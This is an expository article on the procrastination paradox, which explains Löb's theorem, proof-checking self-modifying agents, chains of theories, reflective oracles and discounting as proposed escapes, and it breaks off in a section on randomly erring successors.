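# Logical-induction decision theory and the procrastination paradox

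## The button problem and the logic it rests on

The procrastination paradox is a problem in decision theory and mathematical logic about agents who rely on their successors. An endless line of agents share one goal, and any of them could achieve it at once by pressing a button. Each finds what looks like a good reason to leave the button to a later agent, so nobody ever presses it. Several earlier agent designs fall into this paradox. Logical-induction decision theory (LIDT) is a rule for choosing the action with the best expected result, using probabilities from a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including ones not yet proved or refuted. According to a 2021 argument, LIDT escapes the paradox under certain assumptions.

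The name dates from the end of 2013, when Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, wrote up a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about chains of formal theories and called it the Procrastination Theorem. The note was one of seven short reports from a December workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley (MIRI, *7 new technical reports and a new paper*, 2013). A few months later, Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, told the paradox as a short story about a button that readers can follow without knowing formal logic.

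### One button, endless days

There are infinitely many days, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. On each day n, one agent can either press the button or wait, and A_n is its action. All the agents want somebody to press the button at some time, and none of them cares when. Let G be the sentence "on some day an agent presses the button", and let the value V be 1 if G is true and 0 if G is false.

A single press therefore makes V equal to 1, whether it comes on day 1 or day 4 billion and whatever the agents on other days do. V is 0 only if every agent waits. Seen from outside, the problem is easy, because pressing on day 1 solves it.

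Fallenstein and Soares describe the line of agents as one machine at successive moments. If the machine waits, its source code doesn't change, and it faces exactly the same situation at the next step. What follows applies equally to a single agent that persists and to a row of identical agents.

Today's agent reasons that waiting loses nothing. Tomorrow's agent has the same goal and reasons with the same care, so it will either press, which makes G true, or wait. It would wait only after finding a good argument that somebody presses later, so G is true in that case too. Today's agent therefore waits. Every later agent is in the same position and reasons the same way, so nobody presses, and V is 0.

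In the version that Fallenstein and Soares formalise, the agent presses by default but departs from this as soon as it can show that some other action is at least as good. A tie is therefore enough for it not to press, even though pressing carries no penalty. The problem doesn't depend on how the agent breaks ties. If each press carried a small penalty, an agent convinced that a later agent will press would strictly prefer to avoid the penalty.

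The mistake is easier to see if the line of agents has an end, say day 100. The agent on day 100 has no successor, so it has to press the button if no one has yet. Every earlier agent can justifiably rely on that, and if they all wait, the button is pressed on day 100. Without a last day, each agent still bases its confidence on the next one, but no agent's confidence rests on its own press. There is no contradiction in infinitely many agents each believing G while G is false.

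People see at once that they should press the button, even with endless days ahead, so a theory of good reasoning that gets this case wrong is incomplete. Still, nobody has infinitely many days, which makes a failure confined to infinite problems less serious. Fallenstein and Soares add that the argument for waiting needs only enough trust in the successor's reasoning and hardly depends on how the agents work inside. They were interested in AI systems that rewrite their own code, and such a system has to place some trust in its next version. Removing that trust altogether would get the button pressed, but the agent could not then approve even harmless changes to itself.

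### Two problems that share the name

Fallenstein and Soares took the word "procrastination" from the person who is always going to do some piece of work later, but the likeness is fairly loose. In the blog post *Rational procrastination*, Professor Procrastinate owes somebody an important phone call and plays Farmville instead. He values present pleasure above future pleasure, so a few more hours of delay always look worth it. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Choice and Procrastination* (2000) models a person with self-control problems who chooses from a menu of tasks and only partly foresees her own weakness. Like the agents, she can be wrong about what her later self will do, but her trouble starts with impatience. The agents are perfectly patient, since V weights day 1 and day 4 billion equally, and waiting is no more pleasant than pressing. They still never press, so the patience that would cure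 the professor doesn't help them.

People also use the name for a problem in which the reward grows with the wait. Suppose a press on day n pays n/(n + 1), so one half on day 1, two thirds on day 2, and three quarters on day 3. An agent that keeps waiting for a better offer collects nothing, yet whichever day it presses, the next day would have paid more. There is no best day, for the same reason that there is no largest number below 1. The difficulty here comes from the payoffs, whereas in the button problem pressing today yields the maximum, V = 1, and an agent that waits forever is mistaken about a fact. Working out what LIDT does with growing rewards takes a separate calculation, which belongs with the 2021 argument.

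### Proof, truth and Löb's theorem

The case for waiting relied on tomorrow's agent having "a good argument" that someone will press the button later. Finding the flaw in that reasoning requires a fixed standard for what counts as a good argument, and the early work used formal proof.

Let T be a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, which consists of axioms about the whole numbers and rules of inference. A proof in T is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a computer can check it. Numbers can encode both programs and proofs. T can therefore express sentences about what a given program, such as an agent, will output and about what T itself proves.

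Being true is different from being provable in T. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the classic example, from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Gödel constructed a sentence that is equivalent, in Peano arithmetic, to its own unprovability there. Peano arithmetic does not prove this sentence, so it is true.

The reverse failure would be a proof of something false. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency, which only requires that the theory never prove a contradiction. Imagine a theory that proves G although no agent ever presses. For any particular day, it can also prove that the agent waits on that day. These theorems need not lead to a contradiction, because a proof is finite and can cite only finitely many days, and "no press on days 1 to 1,000" is compatible with a press later on. The theory can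 therefore be consistent even though G is false. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, points out that an earlier sequence of theories, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had introduced, was consistent but unsound.

G and its denial also differ in how they can be confirmed. Assume that each agent is a program that reaches its decision in finite time. If G is true, one can confirm it by running the agents in order until one of them presses. The record of that run amounts to a proof that T can carry out line by line. Fallenstein uses a general form of this fact, which is that if a number with some mechanically checkable property exists, Peano arithmetic can prove that it exists by naming the number and checking it. No finite run can confirm that nobody ever presses, because after a thousand days of waiting an agent might still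 press on day 1,001. Sometimes there is a short proof anyway, for instance when the agents' program plainly consists of the single instruction to wait, but in general there may be none, even if nobody ever presses. Gödel's unprovable sentence has the same form, since it amounts to the claim that no number encodes a proof of a certain kind.

The last piece of logic is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in the 1950s. It answers a question about theories that reason about their own proofs. Everyone who uses Peano arithmetic believes that what it proves is true. Can Peano arithmetic prove this about itself, at least one sentence at a time? Löb's theorem says that it can do so only where the result is of no use:

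*If T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T already proves S.*

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write Löb's theorem as □(□S → S) → □S, where □ means "it is provable that".

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1".
2. By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = 1.

A consistent theory therefore cannot prove the sentence in line 1, even though it looks harmless. Since 0 = 1 is false, that sentence is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which is the claim that T is consistent. So the example also gives us Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency.

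Today's agent justifies waiting partly by reasoning that tomorrow's agent will have an argument for G, so G is true. If both agents reason in T, this step is the sentence "if T proves G, then G". By Löb's theorem, T proves that sentence only if it also proves G. If T does not prove G, an agent that takes the step is assuming something about T that T cannot prove. The formal results of 2013 and 2014 concern what happens to agents whose designers give them this assumption anyway.

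### Choosing by expectation

An agent may also work with probabilities in place of proofs, as LIDT does, and for that it needs the notion of a conditional expectation. The expectation of V is its average over all the cases the agent thinks possible, with each case weighted by its probability. The conditional expectation E[V | A = a] is the average over only those cases in which the agent takes action a. To compute it, add up V times probability over those cases and divide by the probability of a. Suppose an agent's opinions about today are these:

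| Case | Probability | V |
|---|---|---|
| The agent presses (so G is true) | 0.2 | 1 |
| The agent waits and a later agent presses | 0.6 | 1 |
| The agent waits and nobody ever presses | 0.2 | 0 |

The unconditional expectation of V is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Given that the agent presses, it is 0.2/0.2 = 1, and given that it waits, it is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. An agent that chooses by the conditional expectations therefore presses. If the 0.2 in the last row is moved to the middle row, the agent is certain that somebody will press later if it waits. Both conditional expectations are then 1, so the agent, like the procrastinator, sees no advantage in pressing now.

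The definition fails if the agent is certain that it will wait, because pressing then has probability 0 and the formula for pressing gives 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant stress that this can easily happen to an agent that reasons about itself as part of the world, since such an agent may be able to work out what it will do.

Evidential decision theory chooses the action with the highest conditional expectation, while causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, reviews the standard cases in which they disagree. In one, smoking is harmless, but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Smoking is then evidence of cancer but not a cause of it, so the evidential rule advises against smoking and the causal rule gives no reason to abstain. In Newcomb's problem, box B always holds $1,000,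 and a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in box A if it predicted that the agent would take only box A, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, the conditional expectation is $990,000 for taking only box A and $11,000 for taking both. An evidential agent therefore takes only box A, while a causal agent takes both because the money is already in place. Casper judges each theory by whether one would want to commit to it in advance, and by that test the evidential rule fails in the smoking case and the causal rule fails in Newcomb's problem.

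Pressing the button makes G true, so the evidential and causal rules both favour pressing as long as the agent has any doubt that a later agent will press. The rules can differ in how they treat waiting. All the agents run the same program in the same situation, so one agent's waiting is strong evidence that the others wait too, and an evidential agent that takes this into account may put E[V | wait] close to 0. A causal agent does not change its beliefs about the later agents, because its waiting does not cause theirs. If it was certain of a later press, it still expects to gain nothing by pressing. LIDT is an evidential rule. On day n it takes the action a with the highest E_n[V | A_n = a], where E_n is the logical inductor's expectation on that day.

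## 2013–2014: why an agent that acts on proofs never presses

The first formal versions of the button problem concern an agent that acts only on what it can prove. The agent may rewrite its own program or build a successor, and its designers want it to do so only when the change is provably no worse than leaving things alone. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied when such an agent will accept successors built on its own principles, a property called tiling. A year later, Fallenstein and Soares studied the question in a compact model, which also produces the procrastination paradox.

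### An agent that checks proofs before it acts

The agent in the model has a default action for every observation, such as doing nothing. A component called the suggester looks for something better. It may be very clever, but nobody has to trust it, because it must supply a formal proof in T that each action it proposes has expected utility at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the default.

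The designers can see that this agent never expects to do worse than its default. It either takes the default or takes the other action because T proves that action is at least as good, and the designers believe what T proves. This argument assumes that T is sound, which the designers can do because they are reasoning about T from outside.

Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for predicting the physical world, but they argue that it suits reasoning about source code. They add that a self-improving system would probably use some form of logic whenever it needed very high confidence in a property of its next version.

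In the button problem the default is to press, and waiting is at least as good only if a later agent presses. The agent's rule is therefore:

*Wait if T proves that a later agent presses. Otherwise press.*

Strictly speaking, the suggester also has to find the proof, so assume that it finds short ones.

### The proof that waiting is safe

Write H_n for the sentence "on some day after day n, an agent presses". The agent on day n waits if it has checked a proof of H_n in T. Suppose the designers want each agent to be able to rely on a successor that uses the same theory. They add to T, for every sentence S, the axiom "if T proves S, then S". (A standard device, the diagonal lemma, allows axioms to mention the theory they belong to.) The agent on day n can now reason as follows, inside T:

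1. The agent on day n + 1 either presses or waits, since its program has no other outputs.
2. If it waits, it has checked a proof of H_(n+1), so T proves H_(n+1). This follows from its source code.
3. If T proves H_(n+1), then H_(n+1) is true. This is the trust step, and it is one of the added axioms.
4. So either the agent on day n + 1 presses, or an agent presses on some day after that.
5. In both cases an agent presses after day n, which is what H_n claims.

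The suggester finds this proof, and the agent checks it and waits. Since the argument works for every n, every agent waits, and G is false even though T proves it.

Only the trust step assumes more than facts about the programs. Its added axiom has the form to which Löb's theorem applies, so T already proves H_(n+1), without anyone having looked at the successor's source code. Since the added axioms include the one for 0 = 1, the enlarged theory is inconsistent, and a suggester could find a valid proof in favour of any action. One absurd result that Fallenstein and Soares mention is that T would prove every action open to the successor to be at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst possible policy.

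The same five-line argument also works in consistent theories, provided that each agent uses a different theory. The waiting is therefore not just a by-product of inconsistency.

### The Löbian obstacle

Without the added axioms, the agent presses the button. Suppose every agent uses only ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which most mathematicians assume to be consistent. The trust step is then unavailable, so the proof stops at line 3 and the agent presses by default.

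If what ZFC proves about programs is true, no other proof can wrongly make the agent wait. An agent that waits has a proof that a later agent presses, so a later agent does press. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, all the agents run the same program on the same input, so if one waited, they all would, and no later agent would press. The agent therefore presses on day 1.

The problem appears when the agent considers a useful rewrite of itself. To approve it, the agent must prove that the rewrite hands the next decision to the new program, that the new program's default is at least as good as the old one, and that whenever the new program departs from its default, the departure is no worse than the default. The designers established the third point for the original agent by assuming that ZFC is sound. The agent cannot repeat their argument for its successor, because it must reason inside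 ZFC, where it cannot assume that whatever ZFC proves is true. It therefore cannot justify in this way a successor that checks proofs in ZFC, even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle would disappear if the agent knew in advance which action its successor would take and on what proof, since it could then check the proof itself. But people usually want a successor because it will know more or reason better. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) trace the "Vingean principle" to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. This principle requires a theory of trust to cover the case in which the first agent cannot predict what the second will do. The first agent then has to rely on general properties of the second, such as the kind of proof it demands. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares take on the same problem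 for successors far more intelligent than the agent reasoning about them.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that rewriting is better than not rewriting, has the same problem and another one. Fallenstein and Soares treat it as a proof-checking agent that remains one by default. It cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, so it cannot rule out that the machine it would become by default might accept a bad proof for any policy, including, by luck, the best one. It therefore cannot prove that any action is strictly better than its default.

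### Three agents with weaker and weaker theories

One way around Löb's theorem is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T_0 be ZFC. Let T_1 be T_0 together with the axiom "if T_0 proves S, then S" for every sentence S. T_2 adds the same axioms about T_1, and so on. Each theory proves that the one below it is sound, and none has such axioms about itself.

Suppose there are only three days, and the agents on days 1, 2 and 3 use T_2, T_1 and T_0.

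| Day | Theory | What the agent can prove | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | T_0 | Nothing in favour of waiting, since no later day exists | Presses |
| 2 | T_1 | The agent on day 3 presses, or T_0 proves that a later one does. T_0 is sound and no later day exists, so the agent on day 3 presses | Waits |
| 1 | T_2 | The agent on day 2 presses, or T_1 proves that a later one does. T_1 is sound, so an agent presses on day 2 or 3 | Waits |

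The agent on day 3 presses, and both earlier agents were right to wait. If all three used ZFC, the agent on day 1 could not reason this way. It would have to run the later programs to find out what they do, and if it couldn't, it would press. Pressing early does no harm in this example, but if only the agent on day 3 had the tools for the job, refusing to hand it over would be harmful.

Fallenstein and Soares describe the long-term drawbacks of this approach. An agent that starts with T_7 can justify a successor that uses T_6, which can justify one that uses T_5, but after seven rewrites the agent is down to T_0 and can't justify another in this way. Each successor can also prove less than the one before. For example, T_7 proves that T_6 is consistent, which T_6 itself cannot do. Showing that the whole sequence of theories is consistent also requires an assumption beyond ZFC, namely that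 a strongly inaccessible cardinal (a very large infinite number) exists.

Starting with a higher theory only delays the last rewrite. One could combine T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on into a single theory that proves each of them sound. An agent with the combined theory can choose a successor with T_1000 or T_1000000, but from then on the number of rewrites is again finite. Fallenstein and Soares don't regard the ladder as a satisfactory solution, though they think it may point towards better ones.

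### The endless chain

The handovers can continue forever only if the chain of theories has no lowest member. T_1 would prove T_2 sound, T_2 would prove T_3 sound, and so on. Each theory then has to be defined in terms of the next, which looks circular. *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* (Stiennon, 2013) presents a result by Will Sawin that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition.

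A well-defined theory can still be inconsistent, and the theories in the simplest endless chain are. Suppose Peano arithmetic (PA) proves the single statement that, for every n, T_n proves T_(n+1) consistent. Let D be the sentence "at least one theory in the chain is consistent".

1. If D is true, some T_n is consistent. This T_n contains PA, and it proves that T_(n+1) is consistent, so it proves D.
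2. PA together with D is therefore part of a consistent theory, and so is consistent itself.
3. PA together with D can carry out lines 1 and 2, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it is inconsistent.
4. So PA refutes D, and every theory in the chain is inconsistent.

Fallenstein refers in a footnote to a Löbian argument to this effect. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had nevertheless found an endless chain of consistent theories, each of which proves the next one sound. The argument does not apply to this chain because PA cannot prove in a single statement that every theory in it proves the next one sound.

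If the agent on day n uses the theory T_n from such a chain, the five-line proof still works, except that the successor's proofs are now proofs in T_(n+1). The trust step holds because T_n proves that T_(n+1) is sound. So every T_n proves H_n, every agent waits, and nobody ever presses the button. This time the theories are consistent, but they prove a false statement about the button.

The Procrastination Theorem that Yudkowsky wrote up covers every chain of this kind. If each theory in an endless chain extends PA and proves the next one sound, all of them have only nonstandard models. The chain must be definable in arithmetic, as any chain a program can generate is. A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true. The standard model of PA is the ordinary whole numbers, and a nonstandard model also contains further "numbers", each larger than every ordinary one. In such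 a model H_n can be true because an agent presses on a day whose number is one of the extra ones, which counting up from 1 never reaches.

Even in this chain, every successor is weaker than its parent. If T_2 proves a sentence, T_1 can verify that the proof exists and, because T_1 proves that T_2 is sound, can prove the sentence too. T_1 therefore proves everything that T_2 does, and also proves that T_2 is consistent, which T_2 cannot. The agents also believe something false.

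### Ways out and what they give up

An endless chain of theories can be sound if, as in Fallenstein's chain, each theory proves that the next is consistent but not that everything the next proves is true. T_n consists of PA and one more axiom: "if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T_(n+1) is consistent". For any particular n, PA can prove the condition by a mechanical check, so T_n proves that T_(n+1) is consistent. PA can't prove the condition for all n at once, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent, so the argument about D can't be made.

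Fallenstein proves that these theories are consistent by first supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. Then some smallest number n would encode a ZFC proof of a contradiction, and the extra axiom of T_n would add nothing to PA. The theory before it would be PA plus the claim that PA is consistent, and so on back to T_0. ZFC can prove that all of these theories are consistent, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T_0 is consistent. Now suppose T_0 were inconsistent. ZFC could verify that too, and would therefore prove its own consistency, which a consistent theory of this strength cannot do. So if ZFC is consistent, T_0 is as well, and the same follows for the rest of the chain.

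For a goal of the form "X never happens", where a program can check for X day by day, an agent can rely on its successor's proofs if it knows that the successor's theory is consistent. Suppose T_(n+1) proves that X never happens, but X happens on day 50. PA can prove that X happens by following the first 50 days. T_(n+1) contains PA, so it would be inconsistent. T_n proves that T_(n+1) is consistent, so the agent using T_n can rule this case out. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world". An agent with a goal like this can hand over to successors indefinitely, and by one standard measure of a theory's strength (the proof-theoretic ordinal), the loss of strength stops after finitely many steps.

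H_n is a claim that something happens, and no finite number of days without a press refutes it, so the trust step fails for the button. The agents avoid the paradox because their theories are sound and an agent that waits is right that a later one will press. The drawback is that, when the goal is to bring something about, an agent cannot rely on a successor's proof merely because the successor found it.

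Fallenstein and Soares recover some of these goals with discounting, which gives later days less weight. If the days have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, everything after the tenth day can add at most 1/1024 to the total. The claim "the action does at least as well as the default" can therefore be restated in terms of finite stretches of time. It becomes the claim that what the action yields over any finite number of days, plus all the weight that remains after them, is at least what the default yields over any finite stretch. If the utilities and weights are computable fractions, a program can check each instance, so the claim has the form "no counterexample ever turns up", and Fallenstein's chain can handle it.

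Discounting does change the goal, however. If a pressed button gives a reward of 1 on every day from the press onwards, then with these weights pressing on day 1 yields 1 in total and pressing on day 2 yields 1/2. Waiting therefore reduces the total by an amount the agent can calculate, whereas in the original problem waiting loses nothing.

Accounting for the fact that the successor finds its proof a day later does not solve the problem either. Suppose that when the successor proves a sentence, today's agent may conclude only the version with every date moved one day later. "There is a day t on which an agent presses" then becomes "there is a day t + 1 on which an agent presses". This still implies G, so the agent still waits. Applied to all sentences, the rule can also derive a false sentence from a true one. It leads from "there is a t with t = 0" to "there is a t with t + 1 = 0", which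 is false for the whole numbers. A subtler idea of Fallenstein's, "parametric polymorphism", also uses the different times at which parent and child reason, but it is only a partial solution.

### Two accounts of the mistake

The Procrastination Theorem shows that the error is in an axiom. Each inference in the five-line proof is valid, so if the conclusion is false, a premise must be false too, and the only doubtful premise is the trust step. If each theory in an endless chain proves the next one sound, the theories cannot all be true.

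The other account compares the agents' reasoning to a recursion without a base case. A proof by induction needs a starting point and a rule for getting from one case to the next. The agents have the rule, since a press after day n + 1 is also a press after day n, but they have no starting point, because no agent ever presses. The same gap appears in Fallenstein and Soares's formula, which sets the value of waiting equal to the value of whatever the same agent does next. If the agent waits again, the formula only sets the value of waiting equal to itself, which holds whether that value is 0 or 1.

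A last day would provide the base case, as it did for the line of agents that ended on day 100. Even in an endless universe, the first agent can impose an end by building in a counter that goes down at every handover, such as the sequence of theories from T_7 to T_0.

The two accounts agree about which agents fail, but the point about a base case does not rule out every endless line of agents. The agents that use ZFC have endlessly many successors and press on day 1, and Fallenstein's chain is endless and sound. A line fails when each agent's confidence in G comes entirely from the next agent's. A counter prevents that, but it also fixes how many successors an agent can have, the same limit that made the ladder of theories unsatisfactory.

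## 2015: the same problem for agents that reason with probabilities

In the button problem, an agent that acts on probabilities does better to press today if it has the slightest doubt that a later agent will press. Its beliefs about later agents depend on what those agents believe about still later ones. By 2015, researchers at MIRI had an exact model of agents that predict each other in this way, called the reflective oracle. Jessica Taylor, one of its inventors, showed that agents who use it can still all wait forever.

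### Programs that predict each other

In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and each has the other's source code. They cannot both predict each other correctly, because whichever player was about to lose would switch. If each tries to predict the other by running its program, neither finishes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano point out in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) that a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether an ordinary program ever stops, doesn't help, because it cannot in general predict programs that use the oracle themselves.

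A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. The programs can also flip coins, so each returns 1 with some probability. A question consists of a program M, which must halt with probability 1 and return 0 or 1, and a fraction p. The answer O(M, p) obeys three rules:

- If M returns 1 with probability above p, the answer is 1, for "yes".
- If M returns 1 with probability below p, the answer is 0, for "no".
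- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, at random and with any odds.

The last rule avoids contradiction. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether its own probability of returning 1 is above 1/2, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 1/2, the program would always return 0, and if it were below 1/2, the program would always return 1, so the probability must be exactly 1/2. In that case the oracle can answer yes half the time, and the program then returns 1 half the time.

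The oracle's answers depend on what the programs do, which depends on the answers. Fallenstein and colleagues prove with a fixed-point theorem that at least one set of answers fits all programs at once. There are many such sets, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that some are limit-computable. This means a program can keep revising its guess at each answer until the guess is right and stays right, though it may never be able to tell when this has happened. According to the paper, the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify.

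An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. It writes a program that returns 1 with probability (u_1 − u_0 + 1)/2, where u_1 and u_0 are the expected utilities that actions 1 and 0 would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If u_1 = 0.8 and u_0 = 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes action 1. If the utilities are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may pick either action. This is causal decision theory, since the agent compares what its actions cause. Fallenstein and colleagues show that when finitely many such agents play a game, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time.

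### A consistent solution in which nobody presses

Taylor gives each agent utility 1 if it or a later agent presses, and 0 otherwise. For every day n she defines two machines:

*A_n = 1 − O(B_(n+1), 1)*

*B_n = protect(A_n or B_(n+1))*

A_n returns 1 if agent n presses. B_n is the claim that agent n or a later agent presses, so B_(n+1) corresponds to H_n in the proof-based version.

The first line requires agent n to press if B_(n+1) returns 1 with probability below 1, because the oracle must then answer 0. If the probability is exactly 1, the oracle may answer either way, so the agent may press or wait. The general recipe for two actions gives the same rule, since pressing yields 1 and waiting yields whatever B_(n+1) returns.

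Taylor's own formula has a 0 in place of the 1 inside the oracle call. Read literally, it makes an agent wait whenever the oracle reports any chance above zero, even 1 percent, that a later agent presses. But she explains that the agent must press whenever that chance is below 1, which fits the formula given here, so the 0 looks like a slip. The bad solution below exists in both versions.

The second line needs "protect" because B_1 would otherwise run B_2, which would run B_3, and so on forever. Protect(Q) returns 1 with the same probability as the program Q but never runs Q. It asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2 and flips a fair coin. On heads it returns the oracle's answer. On tails it asks about 1/4 if the answer was no, or 3/4 if it was yes, then flips again and keeps halving the range this way. Each flip has an even chance of ending the search, so protect halts with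 probability 1.

Now the failure can be built up step by step:

1. Let the oracle answer yes, for every n and every p below 1, when a machine asks whether "A_n or B_(n+1)" returns 1 with probability above p.
2. Protect only asks about fractions below 1, so it always gets a yes and returns 1. Every B_n therefore returns 1 with probability 1.
3. Since B_(n+1) always returns 1, so does "A_n or B_(n+1)", whatever agent n does. The answers in line 1 are therefore correct.
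4. When agent n asks whether B_(n+1) returns 1 with probability above 1, the probability is exactly at the threshold. The oracle may answer yes, so let it always do so.
5. Every A_n then returns 0, and every agent waits.

The oracle breaks no rule. It is right that B_1 returns 1, but B_1 does so only because of the oracle's answers about B_2, and no press enters the chain anywhere. Some other candidate solutions are:

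| What the agents do | What the B machines return | Allowed? | Is there ever a press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All press | Always 1 | Yes | Yes, on day 1 |
| Each presses with probability 1/2 | Always 1 | Yes | Yes, with probability 1 |
| All wait | Always 1 | Yes | No |
| All wait | Always 0 | No, since the agents would have to press | No |

The rules exclude the last row, which would at least give the agents a true belief. Suppose some B_n returned 1 with probability below 1. B_(n+1) would too, because any press that counts for B_(n+1) also counts for B_n. Agent n would then have to press, which would make B_n return 1 with certainty, a contradiction. So every B_n has to return 1 with certainty, indicating a press, and this allows the agents not to press.

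This failure is milder than that of the proof-based agents, which always wait once they have the trust step. Agents with a reflective oracle may press or wait, depending on which of the many possible oracles they have. A designer would want a guarantee that they press, but neither the rules nor the theorem about Nash equilibria provides one. The theorem covers only finitely many players. With infinitely many days, "all wait" isn't an equilibrium of the actual game, because any one agent could raise its utility from 0 to 1 by pressing.

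### Christiano's probabilistic logic

Reflective oracles grew out of an earlier system by Paul Christiano, and Taylor remarks that this system fails the button problem too. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász present it in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). The paper starts from Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain its own truth predicate, a formula that holds of exactly the true sentences. With such a predicate, one could write a sentence that asserts its own falsehood. The usual responses are to discuss truth only in a second, richer language, or to accept that some sentences are neither true nor false.

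Christiano and his co-authors show that a language can instead contain its own probability function P. The function satisfies a reflection principle: if the probability of a sentence S lies strictly between a and b, then P gives probability 1 to the statement that it does. Take the sentence "this sentence has probability below 1/2". If its probability were below 1/2, the principle would give it probability 1. If its probability were above 1/2, the principle would give it probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so its probability must be exactly 1/2. P gives probability 1 to the statement that this value lies between 0.49 and 0.51, but only 1/2 to the statement that it is below 1/2. This small uncertainty prevents a contradiction, as the oracle's random answers do.

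Taylor calls the two failures similar but not exactly analogous, because the proof for Christiano's logic does not define a future button press recursively. She hoped that a solution for the simpler oracle case would carry over to Christiano's logic.

A theorem about the logic suggests a possible source of its mistake. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses the sentence L, "P(L) is below 1". If P(L) were below 1, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is L itself, so P(L) would be 1, a contradiction. P(L) is therefore 1, which means that P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(L) is below 1. By the reflection principle, P also assigns probability 1 to the statements that P(L) is above 0.9, above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on. No ordinary number is below 1 and above every number in that list. By the theorem, P gives probability zero to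 any set of theories that describe the ordinary whole numbers.

The theorem closely parallels the one Yudkowsky wrote up, although it does not mention the button. Both leave only nonstandard models, in which the button can be pressed on a day that counting never reaches. A reasoner confined to such models could be certain of G even though every agent on an ordinary day waits. The result depends on countable additivity, the rule that lets P combine infinitely many certainties into one. If P only has to combine finitely many, a probability measure over the standard theories can satisfy a version of the reflection principle.

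### Giving distant days less weight

Fallenstein suggested to Taylor that the agents' utility should be a continuous function of their actions. Continuity implies that for any margin, there is a day after which the agents' actions can't change the utility by more than that margin. V is not continuous, because a press counts in full no matter how late it comes.

Discounting is one way to make the utility function continuous. Suppose each day of delay reduces the value of the first press by a tenth. When all the agents wait, the value of waiting today is 0.9 times its value tomorrow. Every day looks the same, so this value v has to satisfy v = 0.9v, and only v = 0 does. Without discounting, the equation is v = v, which the bad solution also satisfies. Discounting prevents a belief in later presses from supporting itself. After 100 days without a press, any later press is worth less than 0.00003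 as valued on day 1, so an expectation above that has to come from presses in the first 100 days. Taylor thought one could probably prove that agents with a continuous utility function choose optimally, but she gave no proof. Some later theorems about trust in successors also assume continuity.

The drawback of requiring continuity is that it rules out some goals. Taylor asks whether a wonderful human civilisation could last long enough before dying to be almost as good as one that lasts forever. With a continuous utility function, the answer is always yes. At a discount of 1 percent a year, the first thousand years carry more than 99.99 percent of the total weight. Somebody who thinks that extinction after a thousand years would be a terrible loss cannot express this with such a discount, and a smaller discount only creates the same problem at a later date. Taylor was unsure whether continuity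 was the right requirement.

### Whether failure with endless days matters

One reader of Taylor's formalisation doubted that the paradox was a problem, because nobody can pass a task on infinitely many times in real life and many ways of reasoning fail when an agent can wait as long as it likes. The reader asked for a finite setting in which this kind of procrastination leads to bad actions.

Taylor agreed that the trouble comes from passing the task on forever. She cares about it because of tiling, the design of an endless sequence of AI systems in which each trusts the next. Christiano's logic and reflective oracles were both candidates for such a design, so their failure counts against them even if the button scenario never occurs.

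This is a good reason to study the paradox, but it doesn't meet the request for a finite example. If there is a last day, agents that use a reflective oracle get the button pressed, because the last agent has no later agent to rely on. The reader accepted Taylor's account of the problem but still found it hard to take infinite cases seriously.

### Successors that err at random

Another proposal, from an online discussion of how an agent could reason about its successors, makes the agents imperfect. An agent takes each action a with a probability proportional to

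*p(a) · e^(α · E[U | a])*

where p(a) is the weight that the action starts with, U is the utility, and α measures how strongly the agent favours better actions. Suppose pressing and waiting start with equal weights, α is 5, pressing is worth 1 and waiting 0.9. The agent then presses with probability 0.62. If waiting is worth nothing, it presses about 149 times in 150.

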